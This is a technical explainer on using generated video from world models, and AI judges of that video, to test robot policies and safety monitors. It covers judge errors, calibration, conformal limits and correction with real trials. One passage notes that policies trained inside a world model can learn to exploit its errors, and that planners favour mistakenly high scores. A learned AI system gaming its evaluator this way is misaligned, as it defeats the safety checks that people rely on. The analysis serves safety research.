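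They then ran the OpenVLA policy in both LIBERO and the world model. In a second experiment, they added random noise to the policy's actions, which made it fail more often and produced movements unfamiliar to the world model. The first row of the table averages four task groups that they report separately.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67% | 42% |
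| Slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| Moderate noise | 6% | 28% |
| Strong noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the unaltered policy and overestimated all the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues point out that it still ranked the three noisy policies correctly, as well as the four groups of tasks for the unaltered policy. But across the two experiments, the slightly noisy policy scored higher in the world model than the unaltered one, although its success rate in LIBERO was more than 50 percentage points lower. The 50% figure has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the reversal could be chance, but the world model still failed to reproduce the large gap between the two policies.

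Even if every run that succeeds in LIBERO was also scored as a success in the world model, about 45% of the slightly noisy policy's failures must have been scored as successes too, since (50 − 9) / (100 − 9) ≈ 0.45. Quevedo and colleagues attribute the overestimates to the world model, which they think is more likely to hallucinate success when the actions are unfamiliar. They did not separately measure how often the judge misread the videos.

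The judge's instructions can also add errors. Because the video is low-resolution, the WorldGym prompt instructs GPT-4o to disregard object identity when necessary. Picking up any object and placing it in the basket can therefore count as success. That is reasonable when a blurred tin could be soup or tomato sauce, but it would also allow a robot to pass after picking up a knife instead of a spoon.

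The judge's accuracy also depends on which frames it sees. When Quevedo and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the first and last frames, it was 59% to 83% accurate on LIBERO recordings, depending on the tasks, and they report much better results with frames from the whole video. But *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that WorldGym's released code uses only frames 0, 20 and 40. Three frames may be enough to show that a cup has reached a plate, but they can easily miss a collision on the way.

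### Partial credit in RoboWorld

A yes-or-no judge can also make the opposite error and report a failure that the policy didn't cause. This happens in the case described earlier, where the policy picks up the right object and the object then vanishes. *RoboWorld* tries to reduce such errors by scoring progress from 0 to 5.

| Score | What happens in the video |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
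| 4 | The robot handles the target object without finishing, or the world model fails after contact |
| 3 | The world model fails as the robot touches the object |
| 2 | The robot comes close to the object but doesn't touch it |
| 1 | The world model fails while the robot approaches |
| 0 | Anything else |

The video has three views, two from fixed cameras and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist view moves quickly and contains the most artefacts, so the prompt tells the judge to use it only for detecting world-model errors and to assess progress from the fixed views. GPT-4o receives one frame per second of each 30-second run, in two batches of 15. If the first batch shows success, the judge skips the second. Otherwise, it scores both separately and the higher score counts.

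This procedure penalises a policy less for artefacts in the generated video, but it has weaknesses as a safety test. If the robot places a cup on a shelf after 10 seconds and knocks it off after 20, the run still scores 5. Taking the higher score also gives the judge two chances to report a false success. If it wrongly reported success for 10% of batches, and its mistakes in the two halves were independent, 19% of unsuccessful runs would score 5.

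The middle scores also combine different events. A 4 can mean that the policy dropped the object or that a world-model error made the object disintegrate, and only the first is evidence against the policy. A run in which the object disintegrates on contact scores higher than one in which the robot stops just short of it, even though nobody knows how the first would have ended. For a safety test, it would be better to report such runs as undecided than to score them.

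*RoboWorld* compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on about 100 generated runs. GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher on average. It sometimes gave a 4 or 5 to a video in which the scene hardly changed. A better world model would not correct these mistakes, because the video already showed that nothing had happened and the judge misread it.

### False alarms on good video

Other judges search for defects instead of success. *RoboGaze* (2026) collected 914 generated videos of robots handling objects, from five video generators, and had people mark what went wrong, when, and how badly. On average, the baseline vision-language judges recognized only 17% of the flawless clips as flawless and reported defects in the rest.

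RoboGaze divides the work among several prompts to the same kind of model, without any additional training:

1. One part of the system breaks the task into steps and lists the objects in the scene.
2. Another divides the video into short windows and matches them to the steps of the task.
3. A router picks up to three of six categories of failure that are relevant to each step, such as instruction-following, object consistency or physical plausibility.
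4. A specialist prompt for each chosen category looks for failures and records the time, evidence and severity of each one.
5. A critic checks every reported failure against the video, and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with another report of the same event.

This raised average accuracy on flawless clips from 17% to 85%. The researchers credit the critic with removing most of the false alarms. For example, it can reject a report that an object disappeared when the robot's arm merely blocked the view.

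Accuracy on flawless clips measures only false alarms, not missed hazards, so a judge that never reported a defect would score 100%. RoboGaze also described defects better than the alternatives. On a score that combines missed and false reports, it was 10.1 to 12.3 points above a published detector given the same list of failure types and slightly more computation. It still missed defects, and when the researchers used it to select generated videos as robot demonstrations, 80% of its selections were good, compared with 71% for the alternative.

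Judges can easily miss a brief defect. In one RoboGaze example, a hand passes through a cup for 0.7 seconds, and a judge that scores overall quality gives the clip 4 out of 5. A judge that receives one frame per second, as in *RoboWorld*, has about a 70% chance of getting a frame from those 0.7 seconds, and would have to recognise the problem from that frame alone.

RoboGaze assesses plausibility and task completion but explicitly excludes safety. A clip with no reported defects may still show actions that a real robot could not carry out. A clear, realistic video of a robot failing its task also counts as defective, because the list of failures includes poor task progress. A safety monitor needs to treat that video, which may be an accurate warning, differently from one in which a cup melts, which mostly indicates a bad forecast.

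### A judge trained on a video game

Fine-tuning can adapt a judge to one kind of video. Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025) did this for a multiplayer video game in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*. Their judge, UNIVERSE, answers questions about which action a player takes and which character appears. They trained it on 32,453 clips of recorded play and changed only 0.07% of the model's parameters, in the layer that passes visual information to the language model.

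None of the vision-language models tested on recorded clips scored above 30% on actions or above 18% on characters without fine-tuning. UNIVERSE scored much higher, but it was trained on recordings of the same game, so its advantage reflects familiarity with that game more than a general ability to judge video.

Hendriksen and colleagues then applied UNIVERSE to 240 generated runs from two world models, and human raters checked its answers. On video from the larger world model, in the part of the game used for training, UNIVERSE answered 75% of questions about actions and 90% of questions about characters correctly. In six unfamiliar settings, its accuracy on actions ranged from 66% to 83%. It did worse on the smaller model's low-resolution video, even though that video showed the familiar setting. The researchers suggest that enlarging the small frames caused the drop. They measured accuracy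 differently on recorded and generated video, so the two sets of results can't be compared to find how much accuracy UNIVERSE loses on generated video.

The reported Cohen's kappa of 0.73 is on the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa mentioned earlier. It measures how well the human raters agreed with each other about the answers, not how well UNIVERSE agreed with people. The raters also saw UNIVERSE's answer before judging it, which may have made them more lenient than if they had answered the questions themselves.

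Tests on recorded clips confirm that frame selection matters. UNIVERSE answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about actions correctly when given two frames spread across a clip, compared with 66% when given the first two frames. A developer can spread the frames this way without any new labels.

### Making the verdicts more reliable

The simplest way to make a judge more consistent is to ask it several times. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a world model, takes the majority of five verdicts on each run. If each verdict had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But all five verdicts are about the same video, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the world model shows the gripper holding a cup that the real robot would have missed, all five verdicts will probably be "success".

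A developer can also warn the judge in its prompt that the video may contain artefacts. *RoboWorld* also tells the judge where to look for them and how to score them. When the judge also used the wrist view to assess progress, its ranking of policies agreed less well with the real ranking. However, *RoboGaze* notes that judges can report too many failures when a prompt tells them to search for some. A warning may therefore replace false successes with false alarms, and a developer would need to measure both.

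Fine-tuning on recordings of real successes and failures can teach a judge what success looks like for a particular robot, but the judge may still misread generated video because the recordings don't contain the world model's artefacts. Training it on generated videos labelled with the real outcomes would expose it to those artefacts, with the same advantages and drawbacks described earlier for evaluators trained on forecasts.

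DreamTrue instead trains its judge on human annotations of generation defects, so the judge has seen distorted video during training. Its scores helped to improve the world model, as described earlier. But when a generated video shows a realistic-looking grasp that would have failed in reality, there is no visible defect for the judge to recognise.

World-VLA-Loop's world model generates a reward with each frame, and that reward can draw on information inside the model that the frames don't show. It can also share the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts a successful grasp, it will probably predict the reward for one too, and no second system checks for the error.

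Human scoring avoids the lenient verdicts that GPT-4o gave to unchanged scenes, but it is slow, so most of these systems automate the scoring. It also doesn't correct errors in the forecast, as the overestimates by BridgeV2W's human raters showed.

### Does a correct ranking mean correct verdicts?

The systems differ in what their researchers compared the verdicts with.

| System | What the judge reports | Comparison |
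|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | Success or failure | Success rates of policies on real robots |
| *RoboWorld* | Progress from 0 to 5 | Real ranking of eight policies, and human scores for about 100 videos |
| *RoboGaze* | Visible defects | Human annotations of 914 videos |
| UNIVERSE | Actions and characters in a game | Human ratings of its answers |

*WorldGym* and *RoboWorld* are the two papers that compare their results with real outcomes, and both compare averages over many runs. The expanded version of *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests policies from starting frames recorded with real robots. It reports that success rates in the world model correlated highly with real ones, and that the method preserved the ranking of policies of different versions, sizes and training stages. *World-Gymnast* also tests its trained policies on real robot arms, which shows whether the training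 worked but not which of the judge's verdicts were right.

*RoboWorld* has the highest reported agreement with real-robot scores. It ran eight policies from the starting frames of RoboArena, a large set of real-robot trials, and generated 4,186 videos. The policies' average scores on these videos had a correlation of 0.989 with their real scores. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, was 0.970. With a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between average scores was 0.944, so the result doesn't depend on one judge model.

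When the researchers replaced the progress scores with success or failure, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. That is a small difference for eight policies. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Swapping two neighbouring policies in a perfect ranking gives Σ d² = 2 and lowers ρ from 1 to about 0.976. The advantage of progress scores therefore amounts to about two such swaps.

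Good agreement on rankings is possible even when many single verdicts are wrong. Let p be a policy's real success rate, s the share of its real successes that the system scores as successes, and f the share of its real failures that the system also scores as successes. The measured success rate is then

m = s p + f (1 − p) = f + (s − f) p.

Suppose the system scores a fraction s of real successes and a smaller fraction f of real failures as successes, and that both fractions are the same for every policy. The measured success rate m then rises linearly with the real success rate p. If s is 70% and f is 40%, three policies with real success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% will have measured rates of 46%, 55% and 64%. The measured rates rank the policies perfectly and their correlation with the real rates is 1, even though the system scores 40% of failures as successes.

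The ranking can fail when the error rates differ between policies, as they did between the unaltered and noisy versions of OpenVLA. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an artefact. This is a particular concern for policies trained inside the world model, which can learn to exploit its errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did in a shooter game.

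The same limit applies to tests in places where nobody has run the robot. *RoboWorld* edited its starting images to show settings such as a nuclear facility, a mine tunnel and an operating room. The policies' scores in these settings correlated at 0.970 with the real ranking, and the paper suggests that the method could support safe testing before deployment. But the real trials took place in the original settings, so the result shows only that the edited backgrounds hardly changed the ranking. It doesn't show how any of the policies would behave in a real mine.

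*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* uses a more detailed test, comparing success rates on individual tasks. It runs three policies on 17 WorldGym tasks in each of five world models, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, and compares the 51 success rates from each world model with real ones. Each rate is still an average over 30 generated runs, so false successes and false failures can cancel out.

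Testing a judge's individual verdicts requires pairing each generated run with a real run from the same starting point and comparing the outcomes. Ma and colleagues do this with human annotators. *RoboWorld* uses the first frames of real trials, so the same comparison is possible for its automated judge, but it reports agreement only for each policy's average. For safety, the most useful figure would be the share of dangerous real runs whose generated versions the judge passed as safe.

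## Detecting and calibrating unreliable verdicts

An evaluator that is accurate on average can still mislead a planner because the planner's search favours actions that score well by mistake. The mistake can be an optimistic forecast by the world model, as Wang and colleagues note, or an error by the evaluator.

Suppose a planner compares 100 action sequences for the racing car, all of which would take the car 10 centimetres off the track. The evaluator estimates the car's distance from the edge, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. For any one sequence, it correctly places the car off the track 84% of the time. But the largest of 100 such errors averages about 25 centimetres, so the best-looking sequence appears to keep the car about 15 centimetres inside the track. With 1,000 sequences, the car appears to stay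 about 22 centimetres inside. Searching more sequences therefore makes the chosen plan look safer, even though it would still take the car off the track.

In practice, candidate sequences differ in how safe they are, so choosing between them is still worthwhile. If the true distances vary as much as the errors, half of the chosen sequence's apparent advantage over the average is real and half is error. Similar sequences also tend to produce similar errors, which weakens the effect. Even so, accuracy measured on randomly chosen forecasts overstates the evaluator's accuracy on the forecasts a planner selects.

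### Values of states that don't exist

Reinforcement learning offers a well-studied case of this problem. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, examined agents that learn partly from transitions simulated by a world model. Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After a simulated step, it moves this estimate towards

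r̂ + γ maxₐ′ Q(ŝ′, a′),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, ŝ′ is the simulated next state and γ discounts later rewards. If ŝ′ can't occur in the real environment, real experience never corrects its value. That value depends only on how the network started out and how it generalises, yet it spreads to real states through the formula.

To show the effect, Aminmansour and colleagues built BorderWorld, a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a border that the agent can't enter. They gave the agent a world model that wrongly predicts that it can, and set all values to 1 at the start. With γ = 0.9, a real state 20 steps from the goal should have a value of about 0.14, but a simulated step into the border gives 0.9. The agent therefore tries to enter the border. In runs of 250,000 steps, the three methods that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states soon stopped improving.

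Two other methods avoided this problem by running the world model backwards. From a real state, the model predicts a state that might have come before it, and the agent moves the predicted state's value towards the real state's value. An impossible state may still get a wrong value, but the agent doesn't use that value to estimate the values of real states.

BorderWorld was built to contain this flaw, so results with ordinary learned models are more informative. The methods that relied on simulated values did worse than an agent with no world model in two of three standard test games, though most did better in the third, Cartpole. Updating the world model during learning didn't reliably solve the problem. The agent goes to places whose values are too high, where it can discover the mistake, but it avoids places whose values are too low, so those mistakes can persist. A physical robot could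 crash while discovering that a value was too high.

### Rejecting impossible forecasts

A planner could also discard forecasts that can't come true. For this purpose, *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate network that judges "targets", the future states that a world model proposes as next steps or subgoals.

Some targets are never possible, such as a game screen with no player on it. Others are real states that the agent can't reach from its current state. In the test game, a player who has picked up a sword can't drop it, so any later target without the sword is unreachable, even though a check of image quality would accept it as realistic.

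The network learns D(s, g), the number of steps the agent takes to reach target g from state s. After each real step from s to s′, it applies the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ matches the target and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. An impossible target never matches, so its estimate keeps growing. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps. If a forecast is supposed to show the next moment but has almost no probability of occurring in one step, the planner rejects it.

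The choice of training targets matters here, as it does for evaluators of forecast images. A common shortcut is to use only states that the agent later reached, so the training data contains no impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues add targets proposed by the world model itself and states from other episodes. These targets need no labels, because the agent's experience shows whether it reached them. The researchers report that the added targets reduced misguided plans and improved performance for several kinds of agent in controlled experiments.

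The method does not replace a safety evaluator, since a crash is a feasible outcome. It might catch some forecasts that an evaluator can't, such as the clean upright pole that averages two possible falls. But the network would have to estimate whether the pole can be upright at the forecast time, not just at some point before then, or a pole that is still upright now would pass. Applying the rule to a robot also requires a way to decide whether a camera image matches a forecast, which is much harder than comparing positions on a grid.

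### Disagreement as a warning sign

The latent safety filter described earlier overrides a robot's actions when it predicts an unavoidable failure. The filter can fail when the world model's training data doesn't include the danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into an area the data doesn't cover. The world model forecasts that the car will instantly jump to a safe place elsewhere. The forecast state looks familiar, so a warning has to be based on the step that led to it.

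They train several networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. The uncertainty of a step is then

u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K values of H,

where K is the number of networks and H measures how spread out a distribution is. The researchers use a version of entropy, H = −ln ∫ p(z)² dz, which has an exact formula for mixtures of normal distributions.

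The subtraction separates ignorance from randomness. Suppose two networks predict where a block will land, with means 2 centimetres apart. If each predicts a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, u is 0.38, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each predicts a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, u is only 0.005, because the networks agree that the landing point is hard to predict. Measuring only how much the predictions vary would mix ignorance with randomness.

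The threshold for u comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error limits by ranking past errors. Steps within a run depend on each other, so Seo and colleagues rank whole runs:

1. They hold back N recorded runs and compute u for every step.
2. They reduce each run to one number, the level that all but a small share of its steps stay below.
3. They sort the N numbers and take the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold ε.

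With 99 runs and α = 0.05, ε is the 95th smallest number. A new run of the same kind has at least a 95% chance of staying below ε for all but that small share of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar steps will exceed ε.

The filter treats steps above the threshold as failures. If ℓ(z) is the ordinary failure score, which is negative for a failure, the new score is

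min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. A state with a good score of 0.5 gets −0.2 if κ = 1 and u exceeds the threshold by 0.2. The filter then plans ahead with this score, so it steers the robot away from positions where an unfamiliar step would become unavoidable.

In one test, the training data consisted only of 1,000 safe runs of the simulated car. The table shows how well the resulting filters classified states with different methods of recognising unfamiliar predictions.

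| Warning sign | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated threshold | 5% | 7% |
| Disagreement, threshold 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |
| Disagreement, threshold 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |
| Total variation between predictions | 3% | 12% |
| Rarity of the state and action | 13% | 2% |
| Rarity of the predicted state alone | 44% | 1% |

The last row shows that a hallucinated state can look ordinary. Raising the threshold by 0.3 made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states.

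A simulated robot arm then had to pull out the middle one of three stacked blocks without toppling the stack. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. However, the uncertainty-aware filter overrode 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished. Using total variation lowered the failure rate to 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished. Among runs that ended in success or failure, the arm failed in 25% with total variation and 22% without it.

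Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a physical arm playing Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower. When they replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, it fell less often with the new filter than with the ordinary one. The conformal limit covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps, and Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the whole system. The method also assumes a safe, familiar starting point with no visual distractions.

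Disagreement among the networks can indicate a bad forecast, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator has misclassified a good one. The networks can also all make the same mistake, since they are trained on the same recordings. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in situations the model classifies as familiar.

### Prediction error is a weaker signal

A world model's prediction error can be a poor guide to whether a plan will fail. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They ran 256 plans at each of four levels of unfamiliarity, from training data to random movements with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error rose with unfamiliarity, but at each level the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Two different world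 models gave the same result.

Small misplacements can decide the outcome while barely changing the average error. The block-pulling experiment fits this explanation, since the ordinary latent filter reduced failures from 41% to 30% while the world model's average error hardly changed.

Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs explain the failures better than the size of the prediction error does. When they changed only the background colour, one world model's planning success fell from 51% to 6%. This supports checking whether an input is familiar. A monitor can also make that check when deciding whether to trust a forecast, whereas it can measure the forecast's error only after the real outcome.

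### From verdicts to calibrated probabilities

A monitor can also report how likely the system is to be safe. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of safety turn out to be safe. Mao and colleagues adjust the network's scores, which are often overconfident, with methods such as isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a never-decreasing curve that maps the scores to the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

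Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed safety across bins of predictions. Calibration reduced this error from 0.55 to 0.01 for the racing car's composite transformer at 180 steps. It worked less well on the physical donkey car, where one monolithic predictor still had an error of 0.24 at 90 steps.

A monitor can have a small calibration error and still not be useful. If half of all cases are safe, a monitor that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a safe case from an unsafe one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), shows this better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the racing car at 180 steps, the composite LSTM had a calibration error of 0.0007 after adjustment but a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

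To put limits on the remaining error, Mao and colleagues use conformal prediction on a separate set of recorded cases, each with a prediction and an actual outcome:

1. They divide the cases into bins of equal size according to the predicted probability.
2. From each bin, they draw N cases at random, with replacement, and repeat this M times.
3. For each draw, they compute δ, the absolute difference between the average prediction and the share of cases that were really safe.
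4. They sort the M values of δ and take the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the bin's error limit, c.
5. When a new prediction g falls into that bin, they report the interval from g − c to g + c.

With α = 0.05 and M = 99, c is the 95th smallest difference. If c is 0.09, a predicted safety of 80% becomes an interval from 71% to 89%.

The advantage of this procedure over testing the evaluator on camera frames is that it compares the whole pipeline's output with what really happened, so the forecaster's usual distortions are present in both calibration and use. If a forecaster often draws an upright pole before a fall, the calibration data will show that such forecasts are less safe than they look, and nobody has to work out whether the forecaster or the evaluator caused the error.

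### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds for the average of a bin, not for each forecast in it. Suppose that half of the cases in a bin are certain to be safe and the other half have a 60% chance of being safe. The average is 80%, so an interval from 71% to 89% contains it, but the interval is wrong for every case because it contains neither 100% nor 60%. Mao and colleagues set out to bound the error for each sequence of images, but their theorem supports only a weaker claim.

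The theorem also compares two random draws from the same bin, so its limit depends on N, the number of cases per draw, which the developer chooses. For a bin of 1,000 cases in which the average prediction and the share of safe cases are both 80%, draws of 100 cases give a limit of about 0.08, and draws of 10,000 give about 0.008. But 1,000 cases determine the true share only to within about 0.025, so the smaller limit would often be too narrow for new data. Both papers state that the guarantee is relative to the fixed, binned dataset.

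In the 2025 experiments, the calibration errors on test data fell within the limits 96% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the system. But the test data came from a random division of the same recordings, so this doesn't show how the limits perform on a new track or in different weather.

Each bin's c is fixed in advance, so an interval can widen only if the network's prediction moves to a bin with a larger c. The procedure therefore doesn't ensure that intervals will widen when the system meets an unfamiliar trajectory, although Mao and colleagues say they will. If the network remains 99% confident in an unfamiliar scene, the interval will be as narrow as in a familiar one.

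Changes to the monitor can invalidate the limits too. Test-time adaptation with MEMO alters the evaluator before each verdict, so limits computed for the original evaluator no longer apply. A developer could fix this by running MEMO on the calibration cases, since it starts afresh with every image and treats them all the same way. That wouldn't work for methods whose changes accumulate during use. Limits from ordinary driving also don't apply to forecasts that a planner has selected for their high scores.

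### Wide intervals on the racing car

The 2023 results show how much the limits can differ between predictors. The table gives average values of c for latent-state predictors trained for one controller.

| Horizon | Composite LSTM | Monolithic LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| k = 20 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| k = 60 | 0.216 | 0.025 |
| k = 100 | 0.294 | 0.019 |
| k = 200 | 0.413 | 0.017 |

Mao and colleagues call these figures widths, but they match the paper's average error bound, which the team adds to and subtracts from each prediction. At 200 steps, a composite prediction of 50% therefore has a range of 9% to 91%. Even a prediction of 100% has a lower limit of about 59%, so an operator who requires a lower limit of at least 90% would never accept a 200-step forecast.

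The paper reports an average of 0.092 for the racing-car limits, but this figure represents neither type of predictor well, because it combines monolithic predictors, which average about 0.016, with composite ones, which average about 0.245. Although the 2025 paper tests different networks, it reports the same average to four decimal places, so the figure was probably carried over. The gap between the two types is specific to the racing car. On the cart pole at 27 steps, the limits were 0.075 for the composite predictor and 0.096 for the monolithic one.

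The wide limits are hard to see in the calibration error, which was only 0.001 for the composite predictor at 200 steps. The error may be this low because most of the predictions were close together. When they all fall in one bin, their errors can cancel, while equal-sized bins separate them.

### Limiting missed dangers, and adjusting for new conditions

Conformal prediction can also limit the false positive rate directly, which may be more useful than an interval around a probability. Seo and colleagues calibrate their threshold only on familiar steps, but a developer could apply the same idea to unsafe outcomes. The developer would collect n recorded cases in which the system actually became unsafe, sort the monitor's predicted probabilities of safety for those cases, and set the threshold at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest. The monitor would then label a case safe only if its probability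 is above that threshold. With 199 unsafe cases and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 190th smallest probability, and the next unsafe case of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of being labeled safe.

This limit holds on average over unsafe cases, however accurate the monitor is, but a poor monitor will meet it by raising many false alarms. The method also needs at least 19 recorded failures to guarantee a 5% limit with a finite threshold.

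Weighted conformal prediction extends such limits to new conditions. It gives each calibration case the importance weight described earlier, which here compares the new conditions with the calibration data. It then sorts the cases and sets the threshold where their cumulative weight reaches 1 − α of the total. The total includes the weight of the new case, and the method ranks that case above all the others.

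Suppose there are 99 calibration cases with a weight of 1 each. If the new case also has a weight of 1, the threshold is the 95th smallest value, as before. If the new case has a weight of 6, it holds 5.7% of the total weight, so the calibration cases can't reach 95%. No finite threshold exists, so the monitor has to treat the new case as undecided. Unlike fixed bins, this method therefore becomes more cautious with unfamiliar inputs.

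The weights may be easier to estimate here than when comparing camera frames with forecast images. The monitor's inputs are camera frames both in calibration and in use, so the two sets are more likely to overlap. But the method still assumes covariate shift, so if the new track is icy and the ice doesn't show in the images, the weights won't reflect the danger.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

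When developers use generated runs to test a policy, they usually want to know its overall success or safety rate. Prediction-powered inference estimates that rate from many generated runs and a small number of real ones. Let s be 1 if the evaluator labels a generated run safe and 0 otherwise, and let a be the outcome of a real run from the same starting point. The estimate is

(average of s over N generated runs) + (average of a − s over n paired runs).

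The second term measures how far off the simulated score is, including errors from both the world model and the evaluator. If the paired starting points are a random sample of all starting points, the estimate is correct on average, even when the simulated scores are badly biased.

For example, suppose 80% of 2,000 generated runs look safe, and the developer also tests 100 other starting points both in the world model and on the robot. For 12 of them, only the generated run is safe, and for 3, only the real run is. The correction is (3 − 12)/100, or −9 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 71%.

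The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the paired results disagree. The variance of the estimate is

Var(s)/N + Var(a − s)/n.

In the example, this gives a margin of error of 7.6 percentage points. If 73 of the 100 real runs were safe, those runs alone would give a margin of 8.7 points, so the 2,000 generated runs add about as much information as 31 more real runs. If only 5 pairs disagreed instead of 15, and 4 of those 5 were falsely safe, the margin would fall to about 4.7 points, the same as from roughly 345 real runs alone.

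A world model that often disagrees with reality can make the estimate less precise than one based on the real trials alone. A modified version avoids this by multiplying the simulated scores by a factor between 0 and 1, which the developer sets using the paired runs. When the factor is 0, the estimate uses only the real trials.

The correction applies to one policy under one set of conditions. The tests with noisy versions of OpenVLA showed that a world model can underestimate one policy and overestimate another, so each policy needs its own real trials. Rare dangers are still hard to measure. If a policy causes a serious accident in 1 of 1,000 runs, 100 real trials have a 90% chance of containing none. The correction then can't show whether the world model has missed that kind of accident.
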